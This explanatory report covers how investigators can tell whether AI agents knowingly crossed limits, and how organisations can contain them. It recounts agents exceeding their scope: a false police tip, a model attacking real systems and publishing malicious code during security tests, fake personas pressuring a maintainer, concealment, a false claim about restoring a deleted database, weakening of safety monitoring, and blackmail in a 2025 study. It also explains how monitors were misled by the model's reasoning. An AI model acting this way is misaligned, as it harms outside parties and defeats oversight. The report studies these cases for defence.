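On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was working on an internal assignment to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, for the Associated Press, that Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

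The police received an ordinary submission through a form that anyone can use. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it identified the sender as an AI model. Anthropic's records later let it identify the model, date and assignment, but it didn't tell the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the submission. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and that the police called the delay unacceptable. The police had almost no useful records of their own, so they depended on Anthropic to look for the incident and report it.

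Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including a case where a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and considers the cases much less serious than the break-ins during security tests. It left out some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and because the organisations asked not to be named. Those are good reasons, but without the details readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of its own model.

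How to interpret the submission depends heavily on the assignment's wording. A model told to invent a task for a page that collects murder tips, and then to perform it, could submit a tip by following the instruction too literally. Much of the responsibility would then lie with the people who gave it access to live websites without blocking submissions. If the assignment told it to stop before sending anything, the submission was either an oversight or a breach of that limit. Anderson mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first, so the distinction arises in practice. Under the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA, the tip might count as uninstructed only if the assignment expressly or implicitly excluded it.

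### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It suggested "benign" over-persistence as a cause but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. When even the developers are unsure why an agent acted as it did, investigators may be tempted to ask the agent.

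When Lemkin asked Replit's agent for its reasons, it replied that it had "panicked". It also told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. The agent could have been wrong about its reasons too, and no one could test those as simply.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, its software typically gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply that fits. If the question comes in a new session, the model may not have the original record. Models may have a limited ability to report on their own processing, but investigators can't yet rely on it. Much of the answer may be a plausible reconstruction that another reader of the transcript could also produce. Models learn from text by people, and a person might write "panicked" after such a mistake. The word doesn't establish that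 anything like panic caused the deletion.

The wording of a question also affects the agent's answer. Someone who asks "Why did you ignore my instruction?" assumes that the agent registered the instruction and disregarded it. Developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, so an agent may accept an accusation that isn't true. A human confession carries some weight because the person risks losing a job or their freedom, but an agent takes no such risk when it confesses. Even human confessions can be false, as Jo Hamilton's guilty plea in the Horizon scandal showed.

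The odds formula for signs of intent gives the same result. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent apologises after 95 percent of its knowing breaches and 90 percent of its honest mistakes. An apology then multiplies the odds of a knowing breach by only about 1.06. If an agent apologises almost whenever a user complains, its apology is weak evidence of whether the breach was knowing.

Anthropic's security incidents raise a similar doubt about the reasons a model gives while it is working. The instructions had described a simulation, but even if Claude Mythos 5 said it believed in one, that belief couldn't fully explain its attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

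An agent's account can still save an investigator time if it contains details the investigator can check. If the insurer's agent says it deleted "Originals" because an email described the contents as duplicates, the investigator can look for that email in the material the agent had read before 14:03. If the email is there, the explanation is plausible. If it isn't, the agent may have invented the explanation during questioning, or the insurer may not have kept everything the agent read.

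## Can tests show whether an agent knew it was crossing a limit?

If the insurer can't rely on an agent's account of itself, it can test the agent. The most thorough investigations of this kind concern Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that attacked real people's and companies' systems in two sets of security tests in 2026. These were hacking exercises, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, so the attack rates don't show how often an office agent would misbehave. But the researchers had full records and could try methods that few employers could.

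### Two tests that reached real systems

In one of the four Anthropic tests in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet, Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve secret text. It was told that it had no internet access. The model got online after about 30 actions and spent most of the next 1,400 trying to publish malicious software in a public code repository. It succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the software. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

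The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately left internet access on. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

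Neither set of instructions expressly told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone. A human tester would assume that limit, because an exercise against a fictional company doesn't authorise breaking into a real one. So whether the model knowingly crossed the limit depends largely on whether it realised its targets were real.

In July, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 hadn't known it was crossing a limit. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the model had uploaded the software "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, after studying the run with four methods.

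### Reading the chain of thought

The simplest method is to read the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Mythos 5's reasoning usually described the internet as a simulation. At action 81, it included the remark that the repository's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it stated that uploading to the real repository would not be okay, but expressed fair confidence that this one was simulated, and the model carried on. This evidence alone makes the attack look like an honest mistake.

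Anthropic checked this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise the signs, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

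The gap between 79 and 1 percent probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, but nobody asked the model anything during the run, and it didn't address the matter for 27 percent of its actions. It had also read that there was no internet access, which was a fair reason for doubt. The other 72 percent are better evidence of the bias, because for those actions the model described what it saw as part of the simulation. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. When it took a position, it nearly always chose the one that allowed it to continue.

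A model doesn't write down everything that influences it, so its chain of thought can be incomplete. It can also persuade whoever reads it. Anthropic gave the transcript to one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews stored runs for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions with the model's reasoning included and about 50 percent without it. An investigator at the insurer would do well to review an agent's actions before reading its explanations.

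Customers often see only a summary of an agent's reasoning, written by another model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's incident with summarised reasoning. Depending on the model, 15 to 45 percent of the transcripts contained refusals to continue. They think the summarising model, not the agent, wrote these refusals. An investigator who had only the summaries could easily mistake them for signs that the agent knew it was doing wrong.

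### Asking questions in the middle of a run

Asking an agent for its reasons after the damage gives a single, poor answer. With a stored transcript, researchers can instead cut the run off at any point, add a question from a human and see how the model replies, then repeat this at hundreds of other points.

Anthropic asked Mythos 5 in this way whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on its plan, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to around 15 percent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the software. The model had been collecting signs of a real internet throughout, so its answers moved against the evidence. The share rose back to around 40 percent after the long transcript was condensed a second time to make room. This is at least consistent with the model's own accumulated text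 having sustained the story that it was in a simulation.

Two other results make the answers look unreliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of cases normally, and in 27 percent when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it had acknowledged possible harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56 percent of cases and said that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in 7 percent. Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but they don't show which answer, if any, was honest.

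The main weakness is that the wording of a question affects the reply. In a separate incident, an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. When asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it said yes 75 percent of the time. When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. The concession was correct, but the second question strongly hints at the answer. The reply therefore shows that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but is much weaker evidence of whether it had considered the matter before it attacked.

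### Inspecting the model's activations

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can search for signs of something the model hasn't written. Anthropic used one tool that translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language and another that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19 percent), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text raised that possibility. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the second tool found activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions, against 8.2 percent in comparable text.

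These results can't establish that the model was lying, and Anthropic considers them inconclusive on their own. The translation tool's output is sometimes made up. For some of the model's answers to researchers' questions, the output also described the model as "building a justification for continuing". In those answers the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the output may only have been a summary of the text.

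Anthropic had sounded surer in its earlier system card for Mythos 5, the document that describes the model's testing. The card said that the model sometimes acted recklessly for a user and that internal analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". That passage concerned other tests, and the two statements are compatible. But an investigator who had read only the system card would have wrongly expected activations to settle the question in September.

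### Rerunning the model with edited evidence

The last method, resampling, doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. Researchers return to a chosen point in a recorded run, change part of the model's input and let it continue many times. If they need several further steps, another model simulates the results of the first model's actions, so those actions have no real effects.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to the malicious upload. In about 11 percent of reruns with the transcript unchanged, the model wrote that its target might be real. With added evidence that the system was real, it did so in 88 percent. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent of reruns, with or without the added evidence. In one rerun, it described the target as either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

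A more explicit edit did work. Researchers added one line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. In the reruns, Mythos 5 never tried to upload the software by its original route, though in 22 percent of them it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model could act on the fact that a target was real when that fact was stated explicitly.

The timing of a rule also mattered. Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in bounds. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, 40 percent of the time when it came three turns earlier, and never without it. The earlier reminder was still in the text the model was processing, but its effect had weakened after a few actions. A claims handler who breaks a rule three minutes after hearing it can hardly claim she didn't know it. Having read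 a rule is therefore weaker evidence of a knowing breach for an agent than for a person.

Opus 4.7 reacted differently. It had recognised that the company it attacked was real and assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. It acted against the company in 69 percent of unedited reruns. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all the remaining actions were read-only. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. So its actions depended on whether it had permission, but it raised that question unprompted in just 1.5 percent of reruns.

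Anthropic draws a strong contrast between the two models, which is mostly justified. Opus 4.7 made a careless assumption and gave up most of the attack when evidence contradicted it, while Mythos 5 voiced more doubt and carried on. But the edits gave Opus 4.7 an explicit notice that it lacked permission, whereas Mythos 5 at first got only hints that its target was real. When researchers told Mythos 5 something equally explicit, it mostly stopped too.

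Resampling also has weaknesses. Invented results can't reproduce the original setting exactly, and a rerun that starts halfway through includes the earlier misconduct, which may encourage more. A model's tendency across reruns can also be a poor guide to what it did in a single run. During a similar test, an unreleased Anthropic research model broke into an outside company's system, then recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, even though the original run suggested that it respects limits once it sees them.

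### Why Anthropic withdrew the honest-mistake reading

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. It now says it was too confident about the model's beliefs, because its only evidence for them was the model's own statements. Its September assessment instead blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, by which it means continuing with a task even when that could lead to harm.

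Anthropic uses "recklessness" more loosely than lawyers, who require awareness of the risk. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of it. It wrote that uploading to the real repository would be wrong, then immediately decided that this one wasn't real. Around that time, it usually acknowledged possible harm when researchers asked. It also never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although its plan involved searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, an odd requirement for a training exercise.

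The evidence doesn't support anything worse than recklessness. Anthropic found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and no goal beyond finishing the exercise. It says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. An honest mistake isn't quite ruled out, since the instructions were false and much of a model's training takes place in simulations. But an honest mistake should have become less likely as evidence built up that the internet was real, and Mythos 5's statements became more confident.

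In AISI's incident, unlike the September incidents, the agent tried to hide what it had done. When another user publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In a person, such concealment would be strong evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. Here it shows that the agent deceived people on purpose, but not that it believed they were real. During the run it had called them "personas" and described them as simulated, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Deceiving a character in a game is different from deceiving a stranger, so the meaning of the concealment still depends on what the agent had registered about its target.

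### Attacks that the model itself called harmful

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this more stringently. They took the run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed it into the kind of summary agents use to keep track of long tasks. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that he was not an authorised target, and that an attack would affect real people. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

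After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with an attempt. When they added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

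Those three runs are alarming, but the instruction came at the end of a summary that still listed the attack among the agent's next steps. An operator would normally state a prohibition in the main instructions. Also, with only 25 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. This mismatch between words and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A direct question may also prompt a model to consider something it doesn't consider while working on a task. In that case the model has the knowledge but isn't using it, which in a person would be closer to carelessness than to defiance.

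Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated are harder to excuse. In 90 percent of its answers, it pointed out that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers' projects do. In 17 percent, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a real stranger, so he couldn't be real. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although that was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that he was simulated. A model that was merely confused should sometimes have erred in the other direction. They therefore consider "motivated reasoning" likely, with completing the task as the motive, but note that they lacked the training information that could confirm it.

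### Have newer models improved, or noticed the test?

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would do the same. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and analysed the reasons the models wrote when they did not try.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
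| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when the attack looked too difficult and might have attacked an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it received were fabricated. Even so, the attacks were outside its task.

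Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either the models' training had improved or they had noticed that they were being tested. The newer models raised the possibility of a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

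Anthropic has some direct evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and gave one copy extra practice on tasks designed to teach limits, including impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the half-trained version averaged about 5.2, the copy with extra practice 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made models lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The comparison is good because the copies had the same starting point. But Anthropic measured the bias in simulated scenarios too, so it can't rule out that the extra practice also made the model better at recognising a test.

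Anthropic's own simulation of a hacking exercise gave worse results for the newer models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates aren't comparable with AISI's, because Anthropic counted a wider range of acts, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

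In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models controlled email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. In the 2026 simulations, harm was instead associated with statements that something was fake.

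Both patterns make sense if a model's behavior depends on what kind of artificial setting it thinks it is in. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks it is in a hacking game may conclude that nobody can get hurt. So recognizing that a setting is artificial can make a model look either better or worse than it would be in real use.

Neither comparison proves that the stated belief caused the behaviour, because in both cases researchers sorted the runs by what the models wrote. A model already inclined to attack may describe the target as fake to rationalize the attack. Resampling is a stronger test of causation because the researcher decides which evidence the model receives. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, the model's statements changed much more than its actions.

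### What an ordinary company could repeat

A company doesn't need a research laboratory for all of this.

| Method | What a company could do | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Read whatever the product records | Often the full text, where customers get a summary |
| Asking questions during a run | Continue from a stored transcript, with the same model version | Usually nothing |
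| Inspecting activations | Possible with a model whose inner workings are public, and specialist staff | Access to the network of a closed model such as Claude |
| Rerunning with edited evidence | Change documents, instructions and results, using dummy tools | Usually, editing the model's private reasoning |

Suppose the insurer wants to test the agent that sent the full customer file to the printers even though it had opened the data policy. The investigator restores the transcript to the point just before the export and connects the agent to a dummy email system. She runs the agent with the transcript unchanged, then with the policy's rule repeated immediately before the export, and then with the rule removed. Separately, she shows the policy and the proposed export to fresh copies of the model and asks whether the policy permits the export.

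If the copies answer that the policy allows the export, the agent probably misunderstood the rule, perhaps because of its wording. If they answer that the policy forbids it and the agent goes ahead anyway, the insurer has found the same mismatch that AISI found in Mythos 5. An agent that stops only when the rule comes last has read the rule but isn't reliably acting on it. An agent that goes ahead even then, and gives a bad argument for why the rule doesn't apply, is much closer to knowingly breaking it.

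A few reruns aren't enough. If the agent had exported the file in all of 25 runs, the insurer could conclude that it nearly always does so in that situation, but distinguishing a 40 percent rate from a 55 percent rate would take several hundred runs. The insurer also needs the model version that did the damage. Developers retire old versions, and once this one is gone, the insurer can still read the transcript but can't question or rerun the agent.

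## What protects an organisation when intent stays unknown?

An investigation into a suspicious export of customer data may take weeks and still not establish why it happened. The insurer can't let exports continue that long, so it has to decide within minutes whether to contain the act, meaning to stop it or limit its damage. It can decide whether anyone deserves blame later, when it has better evidence.

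### How likely does harm have to be?

Suppose an alarm goes off while the claims handler's account is exporting customer records. Let p be the probability that the export will do harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of stopping an export that would have been harmless. If the insurer lets the export run, its expected loss is pL. If it steps in, its expected cost is (1 − p)C, because the stop is needless only when there was no harm to prevent. Stopping is cheaper when

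pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + L).

If a needless stop costs $500 in delayed work and a leak would cost $50,000, stopping an action has the lower expected cost when the probability of a leak is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1 percent. Intent doesn't appear in the formula because the chances of a theft, a mistyped address and an injected instruction all add to that probability in the same way.

In the earlier worked example, about 9 percent of alarms were right, far above the threshold. Stopping all 100 people wrongly flagged each month would cost $50,000, while stopping the 9.5 misusers could save $475,000. The insurer should not stop people who haven't triggered an alarm, though, because only 0.1 percent of staff were misusing their access that month. The formula also assumes a stop prevents all the damage. If half the damage is already done when the alarm goes off, each stop can save only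 $25,000 and the threshold rises to about 2 percent.

### Why blame needs more evidence

The same formula applies to dismissing the claims handler, but every quantity changes. p is the probability that she acted deliberately, or at least recklessly. C is the cost of dismissing an innocent person, which includes her lost income and reputation, a possible legal claim and the effect on colleagues. L is the cost of keeping a guilty one, which containment has already reduced by cutting off her access. If C is $200,000 and L is $50,000, the insurer should be at least 80 percent sure before dismissing her.

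Prosecution needs even more certainty. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 percent. This calculation concerns what is sensible rather than what the law requires. Courts don't put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and many employers can legally dismiss people on much weaker evidence than 80 percent.

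An alarm that is right 9 percent of the time is therefore enough reason to pause an export, but far from enough to dismiss someone. The British Post Office confused these two kinds of decision when it treated shortfalls in branch accounts as grounds for prosecution, rather than as a reason to check the accounts and the software. With AI agents, the equivalent mistake is to blame whichever employee's name is in the log.

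### A refund, one safeguard at a time

Some safeguards reduce the damage whatever the motive. Suppose the insurer has overcharged 400 customers by $50 each. The claims handler asks an agent to refund them, write to them and delete the incorrect invoices. An unrestricted agent could misread the list and refund all 40,000 customers, at a cost of $2 million.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. An agent that handles refunds, for example, can read billing records but not medical letters, and it can send refunds only to the card or bank account the customer paid with. An outsider who takes control of the agent then can't send a refund to a new account. The payment system has to enforce the limit on refunds, because an agent can ignore or misread a rule that exists only in its instructions.

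An AI agent's credentials should expire when its job ends. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, illustrates why with an invented scenario in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In the scenario, a customer support agent keeps relying on permissions that were checked only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling tool uses those permissions to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request separately, as zero trust requires, would have given the attacker far less access.

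Next, the insurer splits the work between agents with different rights. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reading agent reads the billing records and customers' complaints, and passes on only a customer number and an amount. A paying agent doesn't receive the complaints, so it can't follow instructions hidden in them. A third agent sends a fixed letter to the address on file. The outsider might still trick the reading agent into reporting a wrong amount, so the payment system should compare each amount with the original bill.

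Limits on the size and rate of refunds then cap the remaining loss. If the payment system allows at most $60 per refund and 100 refunds an hour, the job takes four hours, and an error that somebody notices within the first hour can cost no more than $6,000. Reducing L from $50,000 to $6,000 also raises the threshold for stopping the agent from about 1 percent to about 8 percent, so the insurer can ignore many weak alarms.

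When the agent deletes the wrong invoices, the system hides them for 30 days before erasing them. Backups cover whatever this misses, provided neither the agent nor the claims handler can delete them too. Michael Thomas, the IT manager at ClickMotive, could delete his employer's backups as well as its other files. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that a person review any request to delete logs. In their example, a malicious employee asks a software update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

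Payments and letters are hard to take back, so a second employee approves the batch before anything goes out. She sees the number of refunds, the total, the largest amount and any customer who wasn't on the original list. The system's designers should decide which steps need approval, as the six agencies advise, because an agent could get that decision wrong too.

| Safeguard | Deliberate misuse | Error | Prompt injection | Main cost |
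|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Blocks misuse outside the job, but not within it | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, though the agent may still obey | Setting up permissions, and delays when a task changes |
| Short-lived credentials | Stops later use of a stolen or forgotten token | Stops an abandoned agent from carrying on | Little help during the job | Jobs that fail when a token expires |
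| Separate rights to read, change and send | Makes it harder to act alone | Catches some errors where the work changes hands | Keeps most hidden instructions away from the agent that pays | More agents to build and maintain |
| Spending and volume limits | Slow the loss, but a patient thief can stay below them | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Slower large jobs, and exceptions to handle |
| Delayed deletion and backups | Reverse a deletion, but not a leak | Same | Same | Storage, and keeping personal data for longer |
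| Approval by a second person | Requires an accomplice or a careless approver | Catches errors visible in the summary | Catches changes visible in the summary | Staff time and delay |

None of these safeguards stops all three kinds of harm. Least privilege and limits are probably the most worthwhile, because they reduce the damage from every cause and don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. This ranking is a judgement, since ASD's ACSC and its partners give no measurements of how much their recommended controls reduce harm.

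### Warn, restrict, suspend, investigate

When an alarm goes off, a company can match its response to the evidence and the possible loss, so it isn't limited to ignoring the alarm or shutting someone out.

| Response | Employee | Agent | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Ask her to confirm the export and give a reason | Restate the limit just before the next action | The request is unusual but plausible |
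| Restrict | Pause exports but leave her other work alone | Withdraw the right to pay or send, but let it keep reading | The chance of harm is above the threshold |
| Suspend | Disable the account and end its open sessions | Halt it, cancel its tokens and stop any agents it started | Serious harm is under way, or a restriction has failed |
| Investigate | Check the files and the work reason, and hear her account | Compare its instructions, inputs and actions, and rerun it | Harm occurred or nearly did |

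Investigation can begin at any stage, and often should begin alongside a restriction.

The same step can do more harm when it affects a person. An employee who loses her access in front of colleagues may feel accused, even if the company restores it an hour later. The insurer can reduce that harm by making pauses routine, explaining that most turn out to involve harmless activity, and keeping them out of personnel files. Pausing an agent hurts nobody's reputation, though it may hold up a whole department's work. It is therefore reasonable to let software restrict agents automatically but have a person decide whether to suspend an employee's access.

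Vendors have started to automate restrictions on AI agents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* that Microsoft introduced Guardian Agents in October to monitor other agents, restrict their access and contain threats. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Warning an agent is less effective than warning a person, because the warning's effect can fade within a few actions, as it did with Mythos 5.

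A suspension can easily leave some access open. The Akhter brothers' employer disabled one brother's account but left the other brother connected. Stopping an agent's program may likewise leave its access tokens valid and its sub-agents running. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting them off from the network and the underlying model (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

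Someone also needs the authority to act outside working hours. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, advises organisations to name in advance the people who may carry out approved and tested containment actions, and to practise preserving evidence such as disk images and memory copies. The alert is about outsiders who attack with AI tools, but both pieces of advice apply to a company's own agents. Shutting an agent down in a hurry can destroy the text it was working from, which may be the best evidence of why it acted.

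### Microsoft Purview scores agents like employees

Microsoft Purview is a set of tools for protecting company data, and its Insider Risk Management feature scores employees' activity. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025) announced that the feature would extend to AI agents, which it compared to human insiders working at machine speed. A public preview began that month. Microsoft planned a general release by late April 2026 and, according to its *Insider risk management for agents* (2026), a version for US government customers in July.

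The software monitors what an agent produces, opens and shares. It compares this activity with indicators the company has chosen and a baseline of normal behaviour, then combines the signals into a risk score and risk level, as Microsoft (2026) explained in reply to a customer in May. An event such as data leaving the company can start the scoring. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* lists other risks that one policy template detects, including attempted prompt injection and sensitive information in an agent's prompts or answers.

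Microsoft's descriptions of coverage are slightly confusing. In December, Microsoft announced that a "Risky Agents" policy applies automatically to every agent hosted on its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry platforms, and that administrators can adjust or delete it. But according to its configuration instructions, administrators need to add agents to policies explicitly, because agents don't inherit coverage from broader policies. Both can be true if the automatic policy is an exception, but administrators should check which agents are on the list. A related Microsoft tool that gives an overview of agents lists other companies' agents but assigns risk levels only to those on Microsoft's own platforms.

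These documents include no detection rate or false-alarm rate for agents. The customer who received the explanation in May later asked for documentation and a list of the indicators. Without error rates, the insurer can't tell whether a high score means a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of harm, so it can't tell whether the score passes its threshold. Its claims agents also handle medical details all day, so an indicator for sensitive information would probably flag a lot of ordinary work.

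The insurer could measure some of this itself. It could have test agents carry out known kinds of misuse with invented data, count how many the software catches, and check a random sample of alerts from real work. If one alert in 20 involved a real risk of a $50,000 loss, pausing the agent at every alert would be worthwhile if each pause cost $500. Even a very accurate score wouldn't show whether misuse was deliberate, because Microsoft designed the score to cover both malicious and inadvertent risks.

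### What governments advise

CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six national cyber security agencies on 1 May. Its most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

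By that standard, the insurer arguably shouldn't let an agent issue refunds, since the job involves money and personal data. But the same document explains how to add human approval to high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies may have set a standard they knew many companies wouldn't meet. Microsoft reports that over 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with its simpler tools in November 2025, although it counted an agent as active if it had been used just once in 28 days.

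In May, the NCSC told companies that an agent is not ready for deployment if they can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Few companies fully understand why their agents act as they do, so a strict reading would rule out most agents. Several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions prompted the NCSC to issue interim advice on 20 August, ahead of formal guidance. Mascellino reports that it recommends giving each agent its own identity, blocking network connections by default and naming a person responsible for each agent's work. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the task needs.

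In their October guidance, a set of ten voluntary practices, NIST, NSA and CISA tell AI developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An insurer could also follow the guidance by deciding in advance how to respond to each kind of incident, rehearsing those responses, and verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work.

All these agencies recommend limited access and a quick way to stop an agent, but they are much less specific about how to set the limits. For example, the insurer could not work out from the advice described here whether to cap refunds at 100 an hour or 1,000.

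### Do approvals become routine clicks?

If the second employee had to approve each of the 400 refunds separately, at 20 seconds each, she would spend more than two hours on it. If only one refund were wrong, approving them all without reading would be correct 399 times out of 400. People who face so many requests may stop reading them, and this consent fatigue is a good reason not to rely on approvals alone.

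A human reviewer can still limit the damage, as the open-source maintainer did when he refused Mythos 5's malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute considered human review critical to limiting the damage in that incident, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. But the maintainer was examining an unusual contribution to his own project, and he may have been far more attentive than someone approving a 60th request in one afternoon.

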